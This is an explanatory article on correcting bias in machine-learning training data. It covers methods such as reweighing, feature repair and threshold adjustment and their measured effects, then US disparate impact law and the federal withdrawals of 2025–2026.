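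$$\bar x=F_{\text{mid}}^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big)$$

At each rank, the shared distribution takes the median of the groups' scores, which for two groups is the midpoint. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so they have the same rank within their groups and both receive 625. After the repair, men and women both average 475 with a standard deviation of 75, and nobody can guess a person's sex from the score. The order within each sex is unchanged, so an employer can still pick out the strongest men and women.

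The repair requires knowing which group each person belongs to. A woman who scores 500, half a standard deviation below the women's average, gets a repaired score of about 438, while a man who scores 500 gets 625. New applicants' groups must also be known, because a model fitted to repaired scores would be unreliable on unrepaired ones. Feldman and colleagues note that the groups need not be defined by the protected attribute itself. For example, the University of Texas admits the top tenth of every high school class in the state, which in effect ranks students within their school, and school is correlated with race.

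An organisation that thinks a full repair would cost too much accuracy can move each score only part of the way. With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the partly repaired score is

$$\bar x_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,\bar x$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5.

Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, and only features whose values have a natural order. In the table of ten applicants, their method would repair the highest degree but not the type of job, the column that best separates the men from the women. Repairing features separately can also leave differences between groups in how the features are related. If test scores and experience rise together among men but not among women, a model could still partly tell the sexes apart after both features have been repaired.

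Later methods deal with this by moving all the features together. They move every group to a shared average using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least overall change. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) takes this approach, with a transformation that also depends on the person's protected attribute. According to *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025), there is a proven limit on how much accuracy such a repair can lose, and this limit is lower when the groups were more alike to begin with. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) uses a conditional version that repairs features only among people who share an accepted attribute, much as local massaging works within each programme.

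### Replacing people's features with prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, discard the original features altogether. Their method invents a small number of prototypes, which are imaginary people with typical combinations of features, and describes everyone by how closely they resemble each one. If $v_k$ is prototype $k$ and $d$ measures distance, a person with features $x$ belongs to prototype $k$ with probability

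$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x,v_j)}}$$

Each prototype also has a prediction $w_k$ between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two prototypes, with predictions of 0.9 and 0.2. Someone who belongs to them with probabilities of 70% and 30% receives a score of $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$.

The algorithm chooses the prototypes and their predictions together, by minimising a weighted sum of three penalties:

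$$L=A_z L_z+A_x L_x+A_y L_y$$

- $L_z$ adds up the differences between the groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype.
- $L_x$ measures how badly one could reconstruct people's original features from their prototypes.
- $L_y$ measures how badly the scores predict the labels.

If $L_z$ is zero, women and men have the same average probability of being matched to each prototype. A score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so the two groups also have the same average score. Their selection rates can still differ once an employer applies a threshold, because two groups with the same average score can have different shares above the threshold.

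Zemel and colleagues propose that an impartial body turn people's features into prototype probabilities and give only those to a bank or employer, which could build any model it liked from them.

They also let the distance measure weight features differently in each group. High marks in economics might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sport might predict it in another. Because the weights can differ, the impartial body has to know a new applicant's group before it can calculate their probabilities.

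### Changing whole records within limits

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, allow both features and labels to be altered but limit how much any record may change. For each combination of group, features and label, their method sets the probability of turning a record with that combination into each other possible record. It chooses these probabilities so that the new data as a whole resemble the old as closely as possible, subject to two conditions.

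One condition keeps the label rates similar across groups. If $\hat Y$ is the new label and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance, then for any groups $a$ and $b$ and either label $y$,

$$\left|\frac{P(\hat Y=y\mid A=a)}{P(\hat Y=y\mid A=b)}-1\right|\le\varepsilon$$

The other condition protects individuals. An organisation sets a penalty $\delta$ for each possible change, and the expected penalty must stay below a limit $c$ for every kind of record:

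$$E\big[\delta\big((x,y),(\hat X,\hat Y)\big)\mid A=a,\,X=x,\,Y=y\big]\le c$$

Without this condition, one could replace every record with another drawn at random from the whole population. The data as a whole would look the same and the groups would have equal rates, but each record would be unrelated to the person it was supposed to describe. Calmon and colleagues apply the limit to each kind of record, because a limit on the overall average would allow very large changes to the records of a few unusual people.

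They tried the method on about 5,000 of the criminal records that ProPublica collected for its study of COMPAS. The label was whether someone had reoffended, and the features were age group, number of earlier crimes and seriousness of the charge. Moving someone to the next age group carried a penalty of 1, and changing "reoffended" to "did not reoffend" a penalty of 2. A penalty of 10,000 in effect ruled out moving someone by two age groups or changing "did not reoffend" to "reoffended". With a tolerance of 10%, the share of each group recorded as reoffending changed as follows.

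| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |

For Black men under 25 who had reoffended, the most common change was to record that they hadn't. The next most common was to move them into the 25 to 45 age group. As a side effect, changes of the second kind raised the recorded reoffending rate among middle-aged white men with one to three earlier crimes.

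Calmon and colleagues chose the penalties to demonstrate the method, and another organisation could set them differently. It could also require equal rates only among people with the same education, for example, which would make this a conditional method as well. Before the model makes a prediction about a new person, the procedure randomly alters that person's features, with probabilities that depend on their group. This step therefore requires the protected attribute, even though the model can work without it.

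### Comparing the methods

Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, measured how four of these methods change the income data before anyone fits a model. In the original data, women were 36% as likely as men to have a high income.

| Training data | Women's rate of high income as a share of men's | People labelled as high earners |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 11,687 |
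| Reweighing | 100% | 11,687 |
| Feature repair | 36% | 11,687 |
| Learned representations | 60% | 4,664 |
| Calmon's optimisation | 82% | 12,330 |

Feature repair leaves labels unchanged by design, so it could not have changed a measure based only on labels. Oldfield and colleagues nonetheless take the figure for feature repair as a sign that it does little on its own. A fair test would examine the decisions of a model fitted to the repaired features.

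Their figures for learned representations are more worrying. The method cut the number of positive labels in the criminal records from 2,795 to 161, and it made every label positive in a set of 1,000 German credit records. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) also describes learned representations as the most aggressive of the pre-processing methods it compared. The software may be part of the reason. AIF360, the toolkit Oldfield and colleagues built their benchmark on, turns the method's scores into labels with a single threshold, so nearly everyone can get the same label if the scores are close together.

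All the methods need the protected attribute for the training data. Whether they also need it for each new person depends on whether they alter the features.

| Method | What it changes | What it equalises in the training data | Needs the attribute when deciding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Labels of borderline people | Acceptance rates | No |
| Reweighing | How much each person counts | Weighted acceptance rates | No |
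| Resampling | How many copies of each person there are | Acceptance rates | No |
| Local massaging and local preferential sampling | Labels or copies, separately for each value of an accepted factor | Acceptance rates among people with the same value | No |
| Feature repair | Values of ordered features | Each feature's distribution | Yes, or a substitute such as school |
| Learned representations | All the features | Average resemblance to each prototype | Yes, if the groups have separate feature weights |
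| Calmon's optimisation | Features and labels, at random and within limits | Label rates, within a tolerance | Yes, to transform the person's features |

An employer that has the sex of past applicants on file but doesn't ask new applicants for theirs can therefore relabel, reweigh or resample its records, with or without an accepted factor. It would have to ask new applicants their sex to use feature repair or Calmon's optimisation.

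## How well does correcting the training data work?

Relabelling, reweighing and resampling equalise acceptance rates in the training data by design. A bank or an employer cares whether a model trained on the corrected data treats new people more equally, and how many extra mistakes it makes.

### The first experiments

Kamiran and Calders split each of their datasets into ten parts. They corrected nine parts, fitted a model to them and tested it on the tenth, which they left uncorrected. They repeated this until they had used every part as the test.

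The researchers first tested deleting the protected attribute, using decision trees, which sort people by a series of simple questions. The table shows the gap in selection rates between the groups.

| Prediction | Attribute included | Attribute deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit, Germany | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
| High income, United States | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
| Violent crime in American communities | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
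| Prestigious job, Netherlands | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

Deletion nearly halved the gap in the Dutch data and barely changed it in the other three datasets. The crime data describe 1,994 communities rather than people, so the gap there is between communities with more and fewer Black residents.

Correcting the data narrowed the gap between men and women much more than deleting sex did. On the income data, a model that gives each person the majority label of the seven most similar people had a gap of 17.9 points. Deleting sex lowered this only slightly, while preferential sampling lowered it to 0.1. With a decision tree, preferential sampling cut the gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Relabelling and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of a small gap and high accuracy, and reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse. Nearly all the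 corrections also worked better than deleting sex together with the features most closely correlated with it, which narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy more.

The loss of accuracy was small because the model was already far from perfect. A model that predicted every label correctly would reproduce the 19.5-point gap in the data. Closing that gap without changing the number of positive predictions would take about 2,100 pairs of changes among 48,842 people, according to the relabelling formula, and would make 8.6% of the predictions wrong. A real model's predictions are uncertain for people near the borderline, so changing them reduces accuracy less.

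Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the original labels, which may be prejudiced. Their experiments therefore show that the methods shrink the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy on those labels, but not that the new decisions are more correct.

Relabelling also had more effect on models that are sensitive to individual examples. When Kamiran and Calders raised the number of similar people used for each prediction from 1 to 19, both the accuracy and the remaining gap grew, presumably because each changed label had less influence on the prediction.

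### Newer comparisons

Oldfield and colleagues scored reweighing on the training data of three standard datasets, and it got a perfect score on each because the reweighing formula guarantees that result. Their test of a fitted model is more informative. A logistic regression trained on the reweighed income data had more equal selection rates across the range of thresholds than one trained on the original data, with about the same accuracy. They published this comparison for only one method on one dataset.

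*Where to Intervene?* compared reweighing, feature repair and learned representations on synthetic data built to protect privacy. An organisation can generate artificial records that resemble its real ones, adding enough noise that no single person's record has much influence on the result, but the noise can widen gaps between groups. The researchers trained three kinds of model on such records, tested them on real people's records and repeated each experiment 20 times.

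Reweighing gave the most consistent results of the three methods. It narrowed the gap in selection rates with a moderate loss of accuracy, but did less to improve equal opportunity. Feature repair made little difference, perhaps because the researchers prepared all the data in one standard way that didn't suit the method. Learned representations nearly closed the gaps but made the predictions much worse, and on the COMPAS data they sometimes gave everyone the same label, so no model could be trained.

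In a simulation of prejudiced lending, reweighing helped only modestly. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) used simulated loan applicants from a richer and a poorer group. In most scenarios, the simulation multiplied the richer group's scores by up to 1.6 and the poorer group's by as little as 0.4 before deciding who qualified. With ordinary training on a fixed dataset, reweighing was the second-fairest method in 9 of 16 scenarios and never the fairest. A constraint that pushed the model towards equal selection rates during training was the fairest in all 16.

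The least favourable result for standard reweighing comes from Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. They compared Kamiran and Calders' weights with equal weights and with weights from a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, keeps those that give the best combinations of fairness and accuracy, and mixes and alters them over 50 generations. For each kind of weights, they trained 1,000 random forests (averages of many decision trees) on each of 20 splits of eleven datasets, then scored the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that the forests offered.

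The standard weights did not do significantly better than equal weights. The evolved weights did, but how often depended on the measure of fairness. They beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets when the aims were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only 2 when the aims were accuracy and similar rates of missed positives. The scores compare the best trade-offs among 1,000 models, whereas an organisation might fit only one, so they don't show that standard reweighing changes nothing. The results suggest that an organisation willing to train many models can find better weights than the formula gives.

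Saini and colleagues also use a hypothetical example to explain why demographic parity is easier to improve. A model accepts neither of the two people in group A and three of the four in group B. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody in group A and accepts only one person in group B. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25, and the model is still right about four of the six people. But it still rejects the one person in group A who deserved acceptance, and it now rejects a deserving person in group B too.

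### Who gains and who loses from reweighing

Ionescu and colleagues measured this effect on a larger scale by simulating data with no prejudice in it. The labels were correct, so any extra errors after reweighing were real errors. For example, the label could be an illness, and a positive prediction an offer of care.

Each dataset contained 10,000 people, with either 20% or 50% in group A and the rest in group B. The illness affected 10% of group B, and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A. Three other features predicted the illness and had the same distribution in both groups. The researchers fitted six kinds of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with and without reweighing, and repeated everything 3,000 times.

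Reweighing changed almost nothing when the illness was equally common in both groups. Otherwise, it helped the group with less illness and harmed the group with more. The table shows the effect on the group with more illness when the model was a logistic regression.

| Group with more illness | Share of all people | Illness rates | Share of its cases missed | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
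|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 13.5% against 10% | Up 6.1 points | 82 |
| A | 50% | 13.5% against 10% | Up 3.6 points | 48 |
| B | 50% | 10% against 7% | Up 5.3 points | 53 |
| B | 80% | 10% against 7% | Up 2.0 points | 20 |

A small group with a high rate of illness, group A, fared worst. The model missed 30.7% of this group's cases before reweighing and 36.8% afterwards. The gap between the groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in group A. In a population of 10,000, the model missed about 16 more cases in group A and about 17 fewer in group B. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every model, so an organisation that checked only accuracy and the gap between the groups would not notice the harm to group A.

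The reweighing formula explains the pattern. Suppose a model includes group membership and estimates everyone's chance of illness, $p$, correctly. Reweighing multiplies the odds for everyone in group $a$ by the same factor, the weight on that group's positive examples divided by the weight on its negative ones:

$$\frac{W(a,1)}{W(a,0)}=\frac{P(Y=1)/P(Y=0)}{P(Y=1\mid A=a)/P(Y=0\mid A=a)}$$

The factor is the odds of illness in the whole population divided by the odds in the group. If group A is a fifth of the population and has an illness rate of 13.5%, and the overall rate is 10.7%, the factor is 0.77 for group A and 1.08 for group B. A score of 50% after reweighing corresponds to a true chance of about 57% in group A and 48% in group B, so the model withholds care from members of group A whose chance of illness is between 50% and 57%.

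The larger group mostly determines the overall rate, so its factor stays close to 1 and the smaller group's scores change more. If the groups were the same size, the cutoff for group A would rise only to 54%.

The other five models showed broadly the same pattern. For the small group with more illness, the share of cases missed rose by between 3.9 and 6.2 percentage points. In that scenario, the decision tree had almost no gap in miss rates before reweighing and a gap of 4.3 percentage points after it.

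These results assume that the labels are correct. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that labels for postpartum depression may not be, because American doctors are less likely to screen women from ethnic minorities for it. If the records understate depression in a minority group, reweighing raises that group's predicted risk and may partly correct the error. The simulation also let every model use group membership. If the models couldn't use it, reweighing would have to act through features correlated with the group, and its effects would be harder to predict.

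Patient records show similar trade-offs. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) predicted which American patients would stop treatment for opioid addiction early. Its models overestimated this risk for Black patients. Corrections before, during and after training reduced some gaps between groups, but often raised error rates for other groups or made the predictions worse overall.

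### Why correcting the data may not make decisions fair

Weighting the training examples doesn't change some models. A model flexible enough to fit every training label has zero total error on the training data, whatever the weights are. Nearest-neighbour models in their usual form don't use weights. Relabelling avoids this problem, because a model that fits every label also fits the changed ones.

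Equalizing the groups' rates in the training data also doesn't guarantee equal rates of positive predictions for new people. In Ionescu's simulation, the weights made the two groups' rates of illness equal in the training data, but only about halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 points when group A was the smaller group and had more illness. Among people with the same features, the odds of illness were twice as high in group A as in group B. But the weights depend only on the groups' overall rates, 13.5% and 10%, whose odds differ by a factor of 1.4. Reweighing therefore removed only about half of the difference in log odds between people with the same features.

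An organisation can also mistake an unfair model for a fair one if its test data contain biased labels. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination in hiring. They used data from an audit designed to separate discrimination from other differences between applicants. Equalising the age groups' positive rates produced models that looked unbiased by the usual measures. But when the researchers corrected the test labels for bias, a gap of 10 percentage points remained. In some conditions, the measured discrimination changed direction.

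The hardest problem is that past decisions determine who is in the data. For example, a bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) proved that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted to be fair on such data will still be unfair to the group the bank had treated more harshly.

For example, suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people who would repay a loan, with credit scores spread evenly from 50 to 100. In the past, the bank lent to all of these people in group A, but only to those above 75 in group B. It now wants equal opportunity, so it sets each group's threshold to approve half of its past borrowers who repaid, which is 75 for group A and 87.5 for group B. Among everyone who would repay, the new rule approves 50 people in group A and only 25 in group B.

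The scores are accurate both in this example and in Kallus and Zhou's simulation of a lender. The unfairness comes entirely from adjusting the thresholds to an unrepresentative set of people. In the simulation, the disadvantaged group's adjusted threshold was always too high.

Ordinary reweighing doesn't solve this, since it uses only the people in the records. Kallus and Zhou instead give more weight to the kinds of people whom past decisions tended to leave out. Their method requires information about the whole population, such as the applications the bank refused. If the bank never lent to a certain kind of applicant, there are no outcomes for that group to weight.

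### Changing the thresholds instead

Post-processing adjusts the trained model's decisions, usually with a separate threshold for each group, and does not change the training data. It was the only approach that worked consistently in the comparison across four public-policy problems, and more recent tests also favour it.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on census, income and health data, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They judged fairness by equalized odds. They suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing. Researchers had usually used it to make error rates exactly equal, while allowing other methods to leave a gap, and a new fairness method could look better simply because its underlying model predicted better.

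Cruz and Hardt's solution, which they call unprocessing, is to take a model trained with a fairness method and choose the thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are and allows a comparison with other models on equal terms. They then took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted its thresholds to allow different amounts of inequality. At every level of inequality, this model was at least as accurate as the others they had trained.

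The two pre-processing methods they tested, learned representations and a method that removes correlations with the protected attribute, offered poor trade-offs. They didn't test relabelling or reweighing. But for a model that includes group membership, reweighing amounts to giving each group its own threshold, as the example of 57% and 48% shows. Post-processing can use the same thresholds or choose better ones, so there is little reason to expect reweighing to beat it for such a model.

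*Where to Intervene?* reached a similar conclusion with private synthetic data. The better of two post-processing methods beat the best pre-processing method in 73% of matched comparisons on a combined score for fairness and predictive performance.

Post-processing can still widen the gap it is meant to reduce. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one such method to models for criminal justice, lending, education and health. The method reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points. The cases are few and some share the same data, but they suggest that an organisation should measure the gap before trying to close it.

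Some of the failures happened because Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records used to train the models. Random forests can fit their training records almost perfectly, so their scores for those people are a poor guide to their scores for anyone else. On American health data, the method widened one random forest's gap from 9 points to 25 when Narla chose the thresholds on the training records, but narrowed it from 9 points to 4 when Narla chose them on separate records.

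A smaller gap between groups didn't always mean better treatment. One lending model predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quartile 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. Post-processing made the rates almost equal, but it did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, when only 20% defaulted. Part of the increase in predicted defaults came from a change in how the method measured accuracy, which gave more weight to catching defaults.

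Post-processing requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Equalising error rates also treats the labels as correct, whereas relabelling tries to correct them. The results in favour of post-processing are therefore strongest where the organisation trusts its labels and is allowed to use the attribute in each decision.

### Weaknesses of the standard datasets

Much of this evidence comes from a few datasets that researchers have reused for years. The best known are German Credit, COMPAS and Adult, which contains the American incomes mentioned above.

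The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 census and is used to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000. Predicting "no" for everyone is right 76% of the time, so a model with 84% accuracy is only 8 percentage points better. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of \$50,000 as the threshold affects how well fairness methods appear to work, and introduced larger, newer census datasets to replace Adult. Income is also an odd thing to test these methods on, because employers and lenders don't choose applicants by predicting whether they already earn more than \$50,000.

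German Credit dates from the 1970s and has only 1,000 records, so small differences between methods mean little. *South German Credit Data* (Grömping, 2019) found that the usual description of the dataset mislabels several columns. One category combines single men with women who are or have been married, so researchers cannot recover everyone's sex, although many studies use sex as the protected attribute.

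The label in the COMPAS dataset partly reflects policing, and some of the dataset's racial groups are tiny. Narla's test set of 1,235 defendants included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. For one model, the largest difference in error rates between racial groups was 100 percentage points, but it fell to 30 points when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people.

None of the three datasets records what the right decision would have been.

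### Balancing images and text

Developers of image and language models also correct their training data, although these data seldom have a column for sex or race.

OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL·E 2. It reported in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) that removing violent and sexual images from the training data had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters might be biased. It trained a classifier to tell the filtered data from the original data, and gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had tended to remove. This almost eliminated the difference between the two words' changes in frequency.

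The correction worked well because OpenAI still had the unfiltered data to compare with. A bank has no equivalent data for the people it refused. The correction restored the original mix of images, including any stereotypes in it, and was not designed to show men and women equally often.

*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a more ambitious correction on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The researchers balanced the data so that men and women appeared equally often and sex was uncorrelated with things such as occupation. Training on the balanced data worked well to stop a model from favouring one sex overall, but was less effective against associations between sex and occupation. It tended to make the model better at classifying images, but could make it worse at finding the right image for a caption.

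One reason associations persist is that unlabelled objects in an image can act as proxies for sex, much as hobbies do in a résumé. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), researchers made each labelled object or activity appear equally often with men and women, but the trained models still exaggerated the links between sex and those labels as much as before.

With text, developers can add examples instead of weighting them. They can rewrite "she is a nurse" as "he is a nurse" and train on both, so the model sees the same occupation with both sexes. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) automated this for gender, race and age. Language models trained on the rewritten text were usually fairer on the researchers' tests and performed about as well on ordinary language tasks. Rewriting removes only the clues that the software recognises, so subtler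 ones, such as dialect or hobbies, can remain.

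## What is disparate impact in law, and where does it still apply?

Most of the experiments described so far tested ways to shrink a gap between groups' selection rates. In US law, such a gap can start a disparate impact claim, which people can win without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. The employer or lender can then try to justify whatever caused the gap. Since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to end this kind of liability, and its progress depends on whether the liability rests on a statute or only on an agency's rules.

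### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power's station in Draper, North Carolina, had employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day in July 1965 that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment, came into force, the company began requiring new recruits to the better-paid departments to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined earlier without diplomas were doing the same jobs well.

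The lower courts found no intent to discriminate behind the new requirements, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers. It held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show they relate to the job.

In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court added that workers can win even against a job-related test if another method would serve the employer equally well and exclude fewer of them. The Court also rejected the company's evidence that its tests were job-related, because the company had compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of their workers, and nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. A hiring model that accurately predicts recruiters' past choices is open to the same objection, because that accuracy is weak evidence that the model can identify who does the job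 well.

In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made these claims harder to win. It accepted looser justifications and required workers to disprove them. Congress reversed much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A claim now has up to three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
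2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer proves this, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that meets its needs with less disparate impact.

A winning claimant can receive back pay and an order to change the practice, but not the compensatory and punitive damages available for intentional discrimination.

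The first step could be a serious obstacle with a model that combines hundreds of features, since no single feature may cause the gap. But under the 1991 Act, a claimant may challenge the whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. The third step may be easier with a model than with a written test. Höltgen and Oliver's work on model multiplicity suggests that a claimant could look for an alternative by refitting the employer's own model.

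Balanced final results don't excuse a first stage that disproportionately excludes one group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written exam, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white candidates. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the exam challenge it. By the same reasoning, an employer can be liable for a résumé-screening model with unequal pass rates even if recruiters later balance the hires.

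### The four-fifths rule

Regulators needed a quick way to decide which gaps to investigate. California introduced one in 1972, and four federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The agencies generally treat a result below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. For the ten job applicants,

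$$\frac{\text{women's selection rate}}{\text{men's selection rate}}=\frac{40\%}{80\%}=0.5<0.8$$

so the employer fails. It would also fail if it had accepted one more woman, which would give a ratio of 0.75.

This is weak evidence of discrimination, because a lottery among the ten would favour men at least this much about a quarter of the time. The guidelines also apply the rule to each job separately. For board jobs, the employer accepted everyone. In education, there were no men to compare with the women. In healthcare, the employer accepted the only woman and one of the two men, which gives men a ratio of 0.5. This is the only adverse impact under the rule for any single job, and it is against men and based on three people.

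The four-fifths rule can miss a real disparity in a large company. Suppose an employer accepts 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The ratio of the acceptance rates is 0.84, so the employer passes, but chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 3,000 times. The rule also compares acceptance rates rather than rejection rates, so an employer that accepts 98% of men and 96% of women passes easily, although it rejects women twice as often.

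For these reasons, the guidelines allow smaller gaps to count when they are both statistically and practically significant, and courts often rely on significance tests. Proving a gap, even a large one, is only the first step of a claim, because the employer can still justify the practice.

### Why unawareness answers only one kind of claim

An employer accused of disparate treatment can reply that its model never receives applicants' sex. That is a good answer unless it chose the model's features in order to discriminate. For example, a bank that uses postcodes to keep out Black applicants is treating them differently because of race, even if its model does not take race as an input.

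Deleting the attribute doesn't answer a disparate impact claim, because the claim starts from the results. Duke Power's diploma requirement didn't mention race either. Deletion raised the New York income model's ratio from 0.44 to 0.87, which would have been enough to pass the four-fifths rule. In Reid and O'Callaghan's simulated company, the ratio was somewhat below four-fifths before deletion and far below it afterward.

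An employer that stops collecting its applicants' sex can't calculate such a ratio at all.

### What the federal government has withdrawn

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, directed agencies to give up disparate impact enforcement. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) quotes the order's aim of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can direct agencies and start the repeal of their rules, but it can't change a statute.

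It has had the most effect on programmes that receive federal money, such as schools and public transport. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in these programmes, but the Supreme Court reads the statute as covering only intentional discrimination. The ban on disparate impact was in agency regulations, and in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Court held that private individuals can't sue to enforce those. Once an agency deletes its regulation, little federal protection against unintended disparities remains. The Justice Department deleted its regulation in December 2025. The Transportation Department did so in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).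 Some states' laws still cover disparate impact, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site.

The law on credit is less settled. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending but doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact. The rules under the act recognised it through an "effects test", which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed with effect from 21 July 2026. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act itself allows disparate impact claims, so a borrower could still ask a court to recognise one, though without the support of the bureau's rule. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the commission's view that these cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race.

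Disparate impact claims have firmer legal support in housing. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but it required claimants to show that a particular policy caused the disparity. In January 2026 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to delete its own disparate impact rule and leave the matter to the courts, but deleting the rule can't overturn the Court's reading of the act. Because the act also covers home loans, a mortgage lender can still face a disparate impact claim where a credit card company might not.

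| Area | Where the disparate impact ban comes from | Federal action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded programmes | Agency regulations | Several agencies have deleted theirs | Claims of intentional discrimination; some state laws |
| Credit other than home loans | Agency rule; the statute is disputed | Effects test removed | Claims of intentional discrimination; some state laws; perhaps the statute |
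| Housing and home loans | Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court reads it | Housing department moved to delete its rule | Private suits; state law |
| Employment | The text of Title VII | Narrower reading; guidance withdrawn | Private suits; state law |

### The withdrawals in employment

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. Its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes disparate treatment and moves away from disparate impact, according to the law firm AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the commission that its disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional.

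On 30 June the EEOC rescinded guidance on voluntary affirmative action, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) describes as covering plans to remedy past discrimination or open up segregated jobs. On 28 October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect. In July it also proposed ending the annual reports in which large employers give the race and sex of their staff by type of job (EEOC, 2026).

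The withdrawal that would affect hiring models most is that of the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned final action for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring, has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, but it still requires that selection methods be job-related.

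Withdrawing the guidelines may help employers in some ways and hurt them in others. The guidelines also explain how to show that a test is job-related, using a method courts had long accepted. The National Law Review notes that without them, employers can still be held liable but lose the recognised way to defend themselves. It advises employers to continue analysing their workforce data and to keep evidence that their selection methods work.

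Title VII itself hasn't changed. Applicants must file a charge with the EEOC before they sue, but they don't need its support to go to court. They have lost the help of a federal investigator, which matters a good deal when the evidence is inside an employer's software.

### The argument over the June opinion

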